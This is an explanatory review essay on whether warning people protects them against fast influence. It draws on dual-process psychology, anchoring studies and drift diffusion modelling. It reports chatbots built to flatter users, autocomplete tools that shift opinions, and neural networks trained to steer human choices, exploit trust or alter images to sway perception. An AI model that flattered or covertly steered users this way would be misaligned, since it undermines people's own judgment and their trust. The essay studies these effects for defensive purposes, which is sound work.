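# Does knowing about it help? User awareness as a defense against fast AI influence

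## What fast influence is, and what being aware of it can mean

Fast influence changes a person's perception, choice or judgment before they reason about it, or without their reasoning about it at all. Supermarkets and advertisers have long used it. AI systems can now find and apply it automatically, one user at a time. Most proposals for protecting people involve informing them, for example that a message comes from an advertiser or an AI, that a chatbot flatters, or that a web page uses a certain trick. These proposals assume that people can better resist an influence they know about. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested that assumption in many settings, with mixed results.

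In one such test, led by researchers at Cornell University, people filled in an online survey on issues such as the death penalty while an AI autocomplete tool suggested answers slanted to one side. Their attitudes moved toward that side, even among people who used none of the suggested text. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* reports that participants tended not to notice the slant or the change in their own views, and that warning them made no difference. The warned participants had been told to be careful. Why did knowing this not help, and would different information, or the same warning at another time, have worked better?

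### Automatic responses and deliberation

The usual explanation starts from dual-process psychology, a family of theories that divide thinking into a quick, intuitive kind and a slow, reflective kind. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) defends a version in which the quick kind, called Type 1, goes first and supplies a default response. Type 1 processes are autonomous, meaning they run whenever their trigger appears, and they make little demand on working memory, the limited store in which people hold and manipulate information. Type 2 processes, which correspond to deliberation, may then override the default or leave it alone. Deliberation needs working memory and the ability to keep a supposition apart from a belief. That ability lets a writer ask "suppose this suggestion is slanted, what would I have written?" without losing track of what is real.

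The evidence for this picture includes experiments on syllogisms, in which participants judged whether a conclusion followed from its premises. In the data that Evans and Stanovich reproduce, 71% of answers accepted an invalid argument for the believable claim that some addictive things are not cigarettes. Only 10% accepted an equally invalid argument for the unbelievable claim that some millionaires are not rich people. When experimenters hurried participants, or made them hold something in memory at the same time, they relied more on belief and less on logic. Their answers shifted toward the intuitive response, whereas they should have shifted toward guessing if the pressure had only made the task harder.

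Whether people rethink a first response depends partly on how right it feels. People who feel confident in an initial answer spend less time rethinking it and change it less often, even on tasks where confidence is unrelated to accuracy. An influence that leaves people feeling sure of their answer therefore makes them somewhat less likely to reconsider it.

Quick responses are not bad in general. Evans and Stanovich call it a fallacy to blame intuition for every error and credit deliberation with every correct answer. In what they call a benign environment, the cues people have learned to rely on are useful, and nobody exploits people for relying on them. An environment becomes hostile when others work out which simple cues trigger the automatic response and arrange those cues to their own advantage, as in advertisements and supermarket floor layouts. An AI system that learns which wording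 gets users to tap fits this description at least as well.

### Speed, consciousness and control

In *The Insidious Number Two*, Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) reject the inference that fast influence must be unconscious and therefore beyond people's control. Descriptions of automatic thinking tend to say that it happens without consciousness, effort, intention or control. Melnikoff and Bargh argue that nobody has shown these four features to correlate, that there are good reasons to think they do not, and that psychologists should stop dividing thinking into two types.

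Pennycook, De Neys, Evans, Stanovich and colleagues (2018) replied that the theory needs only one dividing feature. In 2013, Evans and Stanovich had already reclassified speed and unconsciousness as "typical correlates" and kept autonomy and the use of working memory as the defining features. Melnikoff and Bargh answered that a defining feature that correlates with nothing yields no predictions, and they quoted papers by their opponents that still described Type 1 processing as fast, effortless and unconscious.

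That criticism is fair but not decisive. A theorist can hold that automatic responses are usually fast and often unconscious without claiming that they always are, and Evans and Stanovich do say the correlations are imperfect. Researchers can also study influence without settling how many kinds of thinking there are. Neither side's position lets us infer from the speed of a response alone that the person could not have noticed or stopped it.

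People can notice an influence and still find it hard to control, or fail to notice one they could easily control. In a familiar visual illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. A viewer who has measured the lines still sees one as longer, though they don't have to act on that impression. By contrast, many shoppers never see a pre-ticked box that signs them up for a newsletter, but one who does can untick it in a second. Pointing out the influence would solve the whole problem with the box but very little of the problem with the illusion. Evidence that people fail to notice an influence therefore doesn't show by itself that telling them about it will help.

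*Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) works within dual-process theory but rejects another of its assumptions, that intuition cannot produce certain answers. Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which people answer twice, first under a deadline, a memory load or both, and then again with as much time as they like. In a typical problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. Ten cents springs to mind, but the correct answer is five. Most people who finished with the right answer had already given it in the hurried first stage, whereas the older view holds that people get it right by correcting their first thought. De Neys also cites a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll in which constraints on deliberation lowered accuracy on classic reasoning problems only from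 62% to 52%.

So a sound response can be fast. This leaves open the possibility that a person might resist an influence without stopping to think, if the right response has become quick enough. However, these experiments used logical puzzles, moral dilemmas and money-sharing games, and nobody in them was trying to manipulate the participants.

De Neys raises a further difficulty with a common account of how deliberation starts, in which the reflective system monitors the intuitive one and intervenes when their answers conflict. To detect a conflict, a person would already need to have worked out the reflective answer, which is the effort the account was meant to explain. Outside feedback avoids this circularity because someone whose expectation turns out to be wrong is surprised and starts to think. A warning could serve as such feedback, which is one reason to hope that warnings work. But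 a general warning at the start of a session does not mark any particular response as suspect, so the person still has to work out when to apply it.

### Four things a person can know

"Awareness" can mean at least four kinds of knowledge: users may know that a stimulus is present, that someone intends to influence them, which tactic is in use, and that the influence is working on them. This division draws on *What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (2023), in which Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues sought a usable definition of "subliminal techniques", a term in a draft of the European Union's AI Act. In the narrow scientific sense, a subliminal stimulus is strong enough to affect behavior but too weak for the person to report perceiving it. They considered this definition far too narrow because most of the influence that worries people involves things in plain view.

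Awareness in the narrow sense means awareness of the stimulus. In one experiment that Bermúdez and colleagues describe, sensors tracked a car's energy use and passed the information to the driver as faint vibrations of the seat and seatbelt. Drivers, including those who reported feeling nothing, drove more economically on routes with the vibrations.

Someone can notice a message and still miss the intention behind it. Uber showed drivers who were about to log off how close they were to an arbitrary earnings target, such as being $6 away from making $40. Uber meant this to keep them driving by making it feel like a loss to stop, but a driver may read it as bookkeeping.

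People can know that a message is meant to influence them without knowing how it does so. Everyone knows that a make-up advertisement is meant to sell make-up, but Facebook users in an experiment by Matz and colleagues did not know that the slogan they saw depended on a prediction of their personality. Users whom the researchers predicted to be extroverts read "Dance like no one's watching (but they totally are)", while predicted introverts read "Beauty doesn't have to shout". Matched advertisements led to 50% more purchases, although Bermúdez and colleagues note that other researchers have questioned the study's methods.

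Knowledge of the effect on oneself is the hardest kind to gain. In a well-known logic puzzle, people must choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule, and most pick the cards that the rule mentions. When asked why, they give reasons based on the logic of the task. Evans and Stanovich say they know of no case in which a participant attributed a wrong answer to an established bias of this kind. People's explanations of their own judgments are therefore a poor guide to what influenced them, and it is not unusual that the autocomplete participants saw no change in their views.

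A reader can have one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. Someone who reads a notice that "this AI may be biased" learns something about the source and, at best, gets a hint of a tactic, but can't learn from the notice whether the last paragraph has just influenced them. Bermúdez and colleagues add that awareness is necessary for attempting to correct an influence but does not guarantee success.

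### Recognition, opinion of the source, and resistance

Experiments on defenses also use different measures of success. Recognition means correctly noticing or naming an influence attempt, and researchers measure it by asking people to spot the trick or the fake. Opinion of the source means how trustworthy, objective or likeable people find the person or thing influencing them. Resistance means that a belief or behavior changes less than it would have without the defense. Measuring resistance requires a comparison group that meets the same influence without the defense, because nobody can observe how much a single person would otherwise have changed.

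Researchers usually report such comparisons as d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. By convention, a d of about 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) gives the example of an IQ test, where the standard deviation is about 15 points, so a d of 0.5 is 7.5 points.

In a recent experiment, a warning lowered people's opinion of a chatbot without clearly making them more resistant to its influence. For *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their conduct as reasonable and justified. This is an extreme form of sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with and flatter their users. Some participants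 saw a banner throughout the chat warning that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong. The banner lowered their moral trust in the chatbot by d = 0.18, which puts the average warned participant at about the 43rd percentile of the unwarned group. It lowered their conviction that they had been in the right by d = 0.08, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The contrast is less clear than the paper's title suggests. The 95% confidence interval for that last figure runs from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.03, and the researchers had set 0.15 in advance as the smallest effect that would matter. A benefit as large as the change in trust therefore remains possible. The evidence is firmer for participants' willingness to apologize or make amends. A stronger banner, which added that such validation harms relationships and well-being, left that willingness unchanged, and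 the interval excludes an improvement of more than 0.09. Ibrahim and colleagues did not include recognition among their main outcomes, so it is unclear how many participants noticed that the chatbot was flattering them. The experiment does show that a fall in trust cannot stand in for a measurement of resistance, because participants became more sceptical after a warning but no readier to apologize.

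### From a tenth of a second to several minutes

The influences in this field last anywhere from an instant to a long conversation. The shortest are stimuli that people never consciously perceive. These dominate popular fears about hidden persuasion, but the evidence for their power is poor. According to Bermúdez and colleagues, their effects tend to last no more than about 100 milliseconds, and they seem to trigger an action only when the person already intends it.

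Related claims about unconscious influence have also fared badly. In a famous 1996 experiment by Bargh (who later criticized dual-process theory) and colleagues, students who had read a few words associated with old age reportedly walked down a hallway more slowly, with d = 1.04. Replication Index considers this effect exceptionally large for such a small cause. People still cite the experiment in discussions of AI. Replication Index's *Is Subliminal Manipulation Really the Threat?* (2026) criticizes an article on AI negotiation agents for using this work to support fears of unconscious influence.

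The evidence for fast influence is stronger for quick judgments of things in plain view. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants decided on each of 300 trials whether an array of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. The AI was biased, but participants knew only that it had been trained for the task. They changed their answer on 32.7% of the trials where the AI disagreed with them and 0.3% of those where it agreed. They knew they were seeing an AI's answer, but this part of the experiment did not test whether knowing about the bias would have protected them.

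Fast influence can also act through small repeated actions, such as tapping to accept a suggestion. In an earlier autocomplete experiment, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) showed suggested text about 1.5 seconds after a writer paused, and the writer could accept each word with one key press. Each encounter was brief, but writers had to compose at least five sentences and could see many suggestions. With enough practice, actions become automatic in Evans and Stanovich's sense, so people who at first decide whether to tap may later tap without deciding.

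Influence is fast if it takes effect before the person reasons about it. This can happen even in conversations that last minutes and leave time to reflect, such as the eight-turn chats of Ibrahim and colleagues. De Neys points out that no fixed number of seconds separates intuition from deliberation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on manipulation by chatbots, describes how a manipulator can prevent deliberate scrutiny by hiding its intentions or playing on emotions. Someone may think hard for five minutes about a quarrel with a friend and not at all about why the chatbot's sympathy feels so convincing. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the flattery may work through participants' feelings of being understood and cared for, which their banners did not change, though they did not test this explanation directly.

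Results from one duration do not necessarily carry over to another. A warning that fails when people have minutes to think might still work when they have half a second, because a chatbot can use the extra minutes to build rapport and answer doubts, which a single biased verdict on a row of faces cannot do. Likewise, awareness that helps against fast influence may not help against slow influence. A shopper who has learned to look for pre-ticked boxes knows where to look and what to undo, but a flattering conversation contains nothing so specific to find and reverse.

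## What knowledge must do to stop an influence in time

A person who learns of an influence has to work out how far it has moved their answer, unless it is as easy to undo as a pre-ticked box. In 1994 the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke wrote about this problem as "mental contamination", meaning unconscious or uncontrollable mental processing that leads to unwanted judgments, emotions or behavior, and listed what people need to avoid it. *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996) restates the list: people must notice that a bias has occurred, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over their response to adjust it. Fast influence adds a fifth condition, that they do all this before they act.

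If a writer doesn't notice that their autocomplete tool favors the death penalty, they have no reason to correct for the slant. Persuasion knowledge, which is what people know about the motives and tactics of those who try to influence them, helps mainly with noticing. A writer who does notice may find the suggestions convenient and not care. One who cares may not know which way their opinion has moved, and if they guess wrong they will add to the bias. If they know the direction but not the size, they may correct too little or too much. They may know both and still be unable to shake off the impression, as with a visual illusion. And if they correct their opinion an hour after submitting a survey, their answers will still reflect the bias. Someone who met each of the five conditions 80% of the time, independently of the others, would succeed only about one time in three.

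Wilson and Brekke reviewed experiments in which researchers had alerted people to biasing information, and called the results "seemingly contradictory". Awareness eliminated the contamination in some studies, but in others people adjusted too little, according to a passage from the review quoted by Econlib (2010), an economics website. This variation would make sense if several conditions must hold at once to stop an influence, because a warning that supplies one of them would work only where the others already hold.

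### Correcting for a bias one believes in

People can't observe a bias directly, so they have to guess its direction and size. In the flexible correction model, which Duane Wegener and Richard Petty developed in the 1990s, people correct according to their own theory of the bias, whether or not it is right. Petty, Wegener and White (1998) point out in *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment* that people who overestimate a bias will overcorrect and end up with the opposite one, people who suspect a bias that isn't there will create one, and people who have the direction wrong will make the original bias larger.

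They tested the model on students at Ohio State University, who read a speech in favor of requiring a comprehensive exam for graduation. In an interview printed before the speech, the speaker either praised Ohio State's students or compared them unfavorably with those of the University of Michigan, a rival. Just before giving their opinion of the exam, half of the students read a request not to let their feelings about the speaker affect that opinion.

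In the first experiment, with 120 students, those who saw no such request favored the exam more when the speaker was likable (an average of 0.18, on a standardized scale centered on zero) than when the speaker was dislikable (−0.35). Among students who saw the request, the averages were −0.07 and 0.23, so the likable speaker's advantage slightly reversed. The request did not change how much more persuasive strong arguments were than weak ones, so the students had not simply thought harder about the speech.

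The second experiment, with 56 students, included a group who had reason to read carefully because they believed the exam might start the next year. Without the request, the speaker's likability barely affected their support, which averaged 9.00 for the likable speaker and 8.43 for the dislikable one on a scale from −16 to 16. The request led them to correct for a bias they hardly had, and the dislikable speaker became the more persuasive one. Each combination of conditions had only about seven students, so the size of the reversal is very uncertain, although the first experiment had a result in the same direction.

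Knowing about an influence may not help people who don't want to correct for it. Partway through the second experiment, Michigan's football team beat a previously undefeated Ohio State team, and the researchers separately analyzed the students who took part afterwards. These students reported making little effort to ignore their feelings about the speaker, whether or not they had read the request, and the request did not change their opinions. Petty and colleagues suspect that people may refuse to correct for a dislike that is strong and seems justified. Strong liking, such as for a sympathetic chatbot, might have the same effect, but they did not test that.

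People also overcorrect when they learn that information they have already absorbed is irrelevant. In one study described in *Overcorrection*, participants compared two job candidates. Both had two positive letters of recommendation, and one also had a negative letter that participants later learned was irrelevant. They rated the candidate with the negative letter higher, even though the relevant information about the two was the same. A user who has just read that a chatbot flatters people could likewise discount praise that their work deserved. So a large change in a user's judgment after a warning does not by itself show that the warning worked.

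### Warnings about anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to shift toward a number they considered earlier, even when it is irrelevant. In the best-known demonstration, by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in 1974, people who first considered a random figure of 65% gave higher estimates of African countries' share of the United Nations than people who first considered 10%. Anchoring is a good test of warnings because researchers can measure how large the bias is and how much of it remains after a warning.

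Wilson and colleagues asked 408 students to estimate the number of physicians in the local phone book. All but a control group first received an ID number of about 1,930 and judged whether it was above or below the number of physicians. The researchers regard the influence of such a number as unintentional and unconscious, so it counts as fast even though people may estimate slowly. Seven groups received a warning. The vaguest warning told students only that a number in people's heads can influence later answers, and asked them to be careful. Other warnings added either that large numbers raise estimates, which was true, or that they lower them, which was false. Some students read the warning before they saw the ID number, and others after copying it down. One group read it only after giving an estimate, which they could then revise.

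The control group guessed 219 physicians on average. Every group that had seen the ID number guessed significantly more, and none of the warned groups did significantly better than the group without a warning. The warnings may still have helped. Three groups that learned the true direction before making the comparison averaged 487, 539 and 501, whereas the group that could revise had averaged 745 before its warning. The early warnings may therefore have removed a little under half of the effect, though estimates varied too much to establish this. The students who revised lowered their estimates significantly, but not enough to eliminate the effect.

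Students who read that large numbers lower estimates averaged 641, significantly more than the three groups with the true information combined. They seem to have adjusted upward to correct for the effect they had read about, which took them further from the control group's answer, as the flexible correction model predicts. Some may have wanted to please the researchers, although they answered anonymously. Wilson and colleagues argue that the students with the true information still did not know how much to adjust.

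To correct for an influence, people also need to know which way to adjust. Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010), in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, found that motivating people to be accurate, for example by paying them, moved their estimates further from an anchor only when they were certain which way to adjust. In their example, someone considers whether a buffalo has 500,000 hairs and then guesses 520,000. With money at stake, that person may worry about having gone too far, or the wrong way, and move back toward the anchor of 500,000. A general warning to be careful doesn't remove this uncertainty.

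Warnings do not seem to help with anchors that people come up with themselves. Someone guessing the freezing point of vodka, for instance, may start from that of water. *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring* (Epley and Gilovich, 2005) reported that a warning made people adjust further from such starting points, though not from numbers the experimenter supplied. The relevant experiment had 48 participants. *Forewarning Does Not Increase Adjustment From Self-Generated Anchors* (Smith and Norris, 2019) repeated it with groups of 207, 195 and 197. The warning slightly increased adjustment in one group, made no difference in another and reduced it in the third, with no overall effect.

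In *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*, Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2024) ran three further replications of this line of research with 657 people and found no evidence that warnings weaken either kind of anchoring. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in an online collection of replications, lists another failure, by Kroworsch and colleagues in 2021. Uncertainty about direction is unlikely to explain these results. People who start from the freezing point of water usually know that vodka freezes at a lower temperature, yet on average the warning did not move their estimates further from that starting point.

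Having more time does not seem to be enough either. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested 898 people in four studies and found no stronger anchoring among those who had less time. In one study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that the true length was above or below some figure. Estimates averaged 1,567 km longer after high figures than after low ones, although the rivers were about the same length on average. Participants with a two-minute limit took about half as long as the others, but the limit did not significantly strengthen the effect. They did not report feeling more hurried, so the study may have put little pressure on them.

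People who knew the subject did better. In another of Wilson and colleagues' experiments, 116 students estimated the number of countries in the United Nations, which was 159 at the time. Some had just drawn the number 1,930. Drawing it raised the estimates of students who said they knew little about the question, but not of those who said they knew more. The knowledgeable students could presumably recall an answer, so they had no biased estimate to correct. Knowing about physicians or the United Nations may therefore protect people from anchoring better than knowing about anchoring does.

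Some warnings work well. In *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* (2018), participants evaluated several options after receiving information that selectively repeated points in favor of some of them. Without a warning, the repetition shifted their ratings by 28 points on the study's measure. Other participants were warned that the repetitions came from speakers with vested interests. The average shift for the whole sample was 18 points, which implies a shift of only about 9 in the warned group. This warning told people which information to set aside and why, and they did not have to estimate how far a stray number had moved them.

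### Seeing the influence in others

People can accept that an influence works and still think that it doesn't work on them. Psychologists use the term "bias blind spot" for the tendency to see bias more readily in others than in oneself. Media researchers describe a similar belief, called the third-person effect, that a message sways other people more than oneself. If users of AI systems think this way, they may believe a truthful warning about an influence and still underestimate its effect on them.

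Wilson and colleagues looked for the tendency by asking participants to rate how much the ID number had affected their own estimate and other people's, on a nine-point scale where 5 meant no effect. In the experiment with the warnings, participants' average rating was 5.23 for themselves and 5.53 for others. The gap is small, but participants cannot on average be less affected than the average participant, so some must have been mistaken. Those who reported no effect on themselves guessed 365 physicians, compared with 219 in the control group. In an earlier experiment, 79% reported no effect, and they too guessed higher than people who had seen no number (322 compared with 221).

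The warnings changed what participants believed about other people. Ratings of others ranged from 4.92 among those who had read that large numbers lower estimates to 6.06 among those who read the warning last. But participants did not apply what they had learned to themselves, as their self-ratings did not differ significantly between the warnings.

In a further experiment, the researchers offered dinner for two for the most accurate answer but found no sign that the prize reduced anchoring. Students who could win it with their estimate of the number of physicians rated themselves as less affected than others, while those competing on a different question rated themselves as more affected. Only 22 students gave these ratings, so the result is tentative, but it suggests that effort can make people feel less biased without reducing their bias. An arbitrary number also differs greatly from a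 persuasive message, which gives people more clues that somebody wants to influence them and perhaps more reason to believe they can see through it.

### Head starts and distorted evidence

Even when people become more careful, whether this helps depends on how the influence works. The drift diffusion model, which psychologists and neuroscientists use to describe quick choices between two options, lets us calculate the difference. In this model, a person gathers evidence until they have enough to decide. For example, when someone is offered a subscription, the model represents their evidence as a point that moves up with evidence for accepting and down with evidence for declining. The point starts at z and drifts at an average rate v, while random noise pushes it both ways. If it reaches the upper boundary a first, the person subscribes, and if it reaches 0 first, they decline. People who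 set a higher boundary require more evidence, so they choose more slowly and consistently.

With unit noise and a drift other than zero, the probability of subscribing is

P = (1 − e^(−2vz)) / (1 − e^(−2va))

The chance of subscribing from any position must equal the average of the chances from the positions that could come next. For very small steps, this means ½P″ + vP′ = 0, where the derivatives are with respect to z. P must also be 0 at the lower boundary and 1 at the upper one, and only the formula above satisfies all three requirements.

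Suppose that the evidence favors declining (v = −0.5), the boundary is 1 and the person starts halfway, at 0.5. Noise alone will lead them to subscribe 37.8% of the time. An influence might give the subscription a head start of 0.1, as a preselected option could, or it might distort the evidence, as a misleading description could, so that the drift is only −0.3. Now suppose that a warning makes the person more cautious, doubling the boundary to 2 and moving the neutral starting point to 1. The probabilities of subscribing are then as follows, in an illustration with invented values:

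| | Less cautious (a = 1) | More cautious (a = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| No influence | 37.8% | 26.9% |
| Head start of 0.1 | 47.8% | 31.4% |
| Distorted evidence (v = −0.3) | 42.6% | 35.4% |

Caution cuts the effect of the head start from 10.1 percentage points to 4.5, because a head start of 0.1 is now a smaller part of the distance to the boundary. But it also raises the effect of the distorted evidence from 4.8 points to 8.5, because the person takes in more of that evidence before deciding.

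Even when the evidence is distorted, the cautious person still subscribes less often than the hasty one, unless the distortion is strong enough to make subscribing look like the better choice. With a drift of +0.3, the person subscribes 57.4% of the time at the lower boundary and 64.6% at the higher one, so the warning makes the outcome worse. With the weaker distortion, enough caution eventually helps. The influence adds 11.2 points at a boundary of 4 but only 6.5 at a boundary of 8, because someone that careful nearly always declines. But caution slows the decision. Without any influence, doubling the boundary from 1 to 2 already makes the average decision take almost four times as long.

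### Which influences are head starts

Zhao, Coady and Bhatia (2022), in *Computational mechanisms for context-based behavioral interventions*, fitted this model to 19 common interventions for steering choices. About 600 people chose between pairs of restaurants and another 600 between pairs of health insurance plans. Each person made 160 choices with one of the interventions and 160 without. The session lasted about an hour, so each choice took seconds. Head starts, distorted evidence and caution affect response times differently, so the researchers could estimate each from the choices and their timing.

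Defaults, where the screen showed one option as already selected, gave that option a mild head start but did not shift people's evaluation of the options in its favor. Recommendations, which marked an option as the experimenters' choice, and social norms, which marked it as the more popular one, gave it a head start and also moved the drift toward it. Time pressure lowered the boundary, which by the formula makes any head start more powerful. It also changed how people weighed the options, in favor of better restaurants in one experiment and cheaper insurance in the other. Asking people which option to reject rather than which to accept raised the boundary in both experiments, and in the restaurant experiment it also gave the cheaper option a head start.

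Based on these results, caution should protect people better from a preselected option than from a recommendation, and an AI system's advice resembles a recommendation. This is a prediction, because Zhao and colleagues did not warn participants or test whether they knew of the influence. They add that some of the head starts may have developed over many similar choices and might not appear in someone making a single decision.

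A warning also may not make people more cautious. One of the 19 interventions, an instruction to choose only when completely certain, raised the boundary for restaurants but not for insurance plans, where people may already have been careful. Its overall effect was among the weakest. Telling people they would have to justify one of their choices in writing raised the boundary strongly in both experiments.

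## Machine-optimized images and rewards that shift quick choices

Zhao and colleagues compared defaults, recommendations and time pressure, which were already familiar techniques, but machines can also search for new ones. A computer can try thousands of manipulations on a model that predicts how people respond, then use only the best on people. Researchers have done this with rewards and images, mostly for choices that take seconds or less. Their experiments show that such influence works on people, but hardly any test whether knowing about it helps them resist it.

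### Rewards that steer a choice

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built such a system from two neural networks. They trained the first on records of people doing a simple task, until it could predict a person's next choice from their earlier choices and the results. They then trained the second network on this simulated person, because training it on real people would have taken far too long. The second network controlled parts of the task, such as which choices were rewarded, and the training reinforced whatever moved the simulated choices toward a goal the researchers had set. Finally, the researchers had the second network run the task for new participants.

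In the first task, participants made 100 choices between two squares. After each choice, they saw a smiley face if they had won a cent or a sad face if they had not. They did not see what was behind the other square. The network's goal was to make them prefer one square, the target, but it had to place exactly 25 rewards behind each. The 157 online participants chose the target 70% of the time, although equal rewards might suggest 50%.

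Simulations showed how the network did this. It placed rewards behind the target when the person was likely to choose it, and behind the other square when the person was unlikely to choose that one, so the person missed most of the other square's rewards. It began with a run of rewards for the target, then gave them only occasionally, which saved some for later. If the person switched to the other square, the network briefly placed rewards behind the target more often.

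Participants had good reason to prefer the target, because it had rewarded them better in their experience. In drift diffusion terms, the rewards distorted the evidence rather than just giving one option a head start. Studying the results more carefully would therefore have given participants more reason to choose the target. Someone who knew the trick could have defeated it by ignoring the results, for example by tossing a coin for each choice. They would have chosen the target about half the time and still collected 25 rewards on average, because the two squares held 50 between them.

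The steering also depended on an accurate model of the chooser. A network trained against a simple learning algorithm got that algorithm to choose the target 73% of the time, but the rate was only 58% against the imitation of human players. The network trained to steer humans got the algorithm to choose the target 55% of the time.

The second task was faster. Participants saw 350 signals and had to press the space bar for the common one, which made up 90% of them, and do nothing for the rare one. The network could not observe the participants and decided only when the rare signals would appear. The 139 people who faced its schedule made 11.7 errors on average, a modest increase over the 9.5 made when the rare signals came at random. The network put more of the rare signals toward the end, when people make more mistakes, but spread them out enough that people did not stay alert.

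The third task was a trust game of ten rounds. In each round, participants received 20 units of money and could send any part of it to their partner, a network. The researchers tripled the amount sent, and the partner could return some of it. One version of the network, trained to earn as much as possible, played with 209 people. It repaid generously at first and then much less, with nothing in the last round, and earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. Another version, trained to equalize earnings, played with 155 people and left a smaller gap between the two players' earnings, so the same method can also serve people's interests. The game gave participants time to think, which makes it the least clear case of fast influence among the three tasks.

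Participants agreed to an online consent form before each task. Dezfouli and colleagues say in the supplement that they changed the introductory pages of the first two tasks to meet ethics requirements, but they do not give the wording. They do not report warning any group or asking participants what they noticed. The study shows that people are vulnerable to this kind of steering, but it does not test whether awareness helps them resist it.

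### Detecting the steering from records

A user would struggle to notice such a schedule, because most of the evidence for it lies in rewards they never see. Someone with access to the records might do better. In *Attractor Inversion* (2026), George, Iyer and colleagues fitted networks with only four internal units, small enough to inspect, to people's behavior in a two-option reward task and a press-or-don't-press task. For each kind of event, such as choosing a certain option and winning nothing, the researchers calculated the preference a person would settle on if that event kept repeating.

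In the reward task, steering raised the preference for repeating a choice from −0.24 to 1.11 after one kind of unrewarded choice. If these figures are log-odds, the probability of choosing the same option rose from about 44% to 75%. George and colleagues found no significant change after rewarded choices. The steering seems to have changed mainly how people reacted to unrewarded choices, which fits the tactic of rewarding choices only occasionally.

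They propose that auditors fit such a model to each user's activity log and flag anyone whose preferences drift outside the normal range. The auditor would then know what the user doesn't, and could take as long as needed to act on it. But because the audit relies on changes in behavior, it could catch steering only after it had started to work.

George and colleagues also report that people's responses without steering predict their susceptibility to it (a correlation of −0.60), and that 36% of people resisted. Those who resisted had almost no preference to begin with. If the researchers measured susceptibility as change from the unsteered responses, random error in those responses would produce part of the correlation by itself. If the prediction holds up, a company could use it to protect the most susceptible users or to target them.

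### Image changes that people hardly see

An adversarial image is a picture altered, usually very slightly, so that an image-recognition network misclassifies it. The attacker calculates how each pixel affects the network's answer, shifts every pixel a little in the direction that favors a wrong answer, and repeats this while keeping the total change within a fixed limit. The network may then mistake an elephant for a clock, while people still see an elephant, perhaps with some noise.

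*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such changes influence people too. In the first experiment, 38 people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and had to choose between two labels such as "dog" and "cat". Some pictures carried an alteration that pushed networks toward the wrong label, while others carried the same alteration upside down, which has little effect on networks. The upright alteration raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval), with an effect size of d = 0.66.

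An earlier paper, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), looked at cases where both available labels were wrong. When people answered quickly, they leaned toward the label that the alteration favored, but the lean was not significant when they answered slowly. This does not show that thinking longer removed the influence, because participants set their own pace and may have answered quickly when the alteration had made them more confident.

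The effect persisted without a time limit. In three further experiments with about 390 people each, participants compared two altered versions of one photograph for as long as they liked and picked the one that looked more like a given thing, such as a cat. They tended to pick the version that the networks scored as the closer match, even when no color value had changed by more than 2 on a scale of about 250. The effect at that level was small, with d close to 0.2. In one of these experiments, participants' choices matched the alteration on 52% of trials, compared with 85% for a network not used to create the images.

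Some of these questions had no sensible answer, such as which of two pictures of an omelet looks more like a cat. When the researchers asked what a picture showed, participants made few errors, even with larger alterations. So the alterations seem to act as a tie-breaker and do not make people see something that isn't there. Veerabadran and colleagues worry that a weak effect could still matter when a machine applies it to many people, for example by making a politician look more trustworthy, but they did not test such judgments. They told participants that their answers would be compared with a machine's, and they report no group that knew about the alterations.

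Psychologists had already disagreed about whether people and machines make the same visual mistakes. If they do, a manipulator can test images on a machine to look for ones that mislead people. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed 200 people 48 strange patterns that a network had labelled as familiar objects. When asked to guess the machine's label, participants picked it over a random alternative 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. When choosing among all 48 labels, 88% of participants did better than chance.

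Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that a participant could count as better than chance after matching the machine on only two of the 48 patterns. The average match was about 10%, compared with 2% for guessing, and none of the 335 participants matched the machine on half of the patterns. In a new experiment with four labels to choose from, participants picked the machine's label 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random, but 28.5% of the time when the alternatives shared obvious features of the pattern, such as an orange curve, which is barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

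These figures are compatible because people pick up some of the features that drive a network's answer, but usually not enough to identify the same object. The small effects in the later experiments with photographs also suggest that people and machines share some sensitivities, and that an easily fooled machine is only a rough guide to what will influence a person.

A manipulator can improve the model that guides image design by fitting it to one person. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, generated handwritten digits that lie between two numbers, such as a shape that some people read as 3 and others as 5. They trained networks to predict how people read these digits, using 116,715 answers from 246 people online. Then they adjusted a network to each of 18 people in a laboratory, using about 500 of that person's answers, and designed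 new digits that two particular people should read differently.

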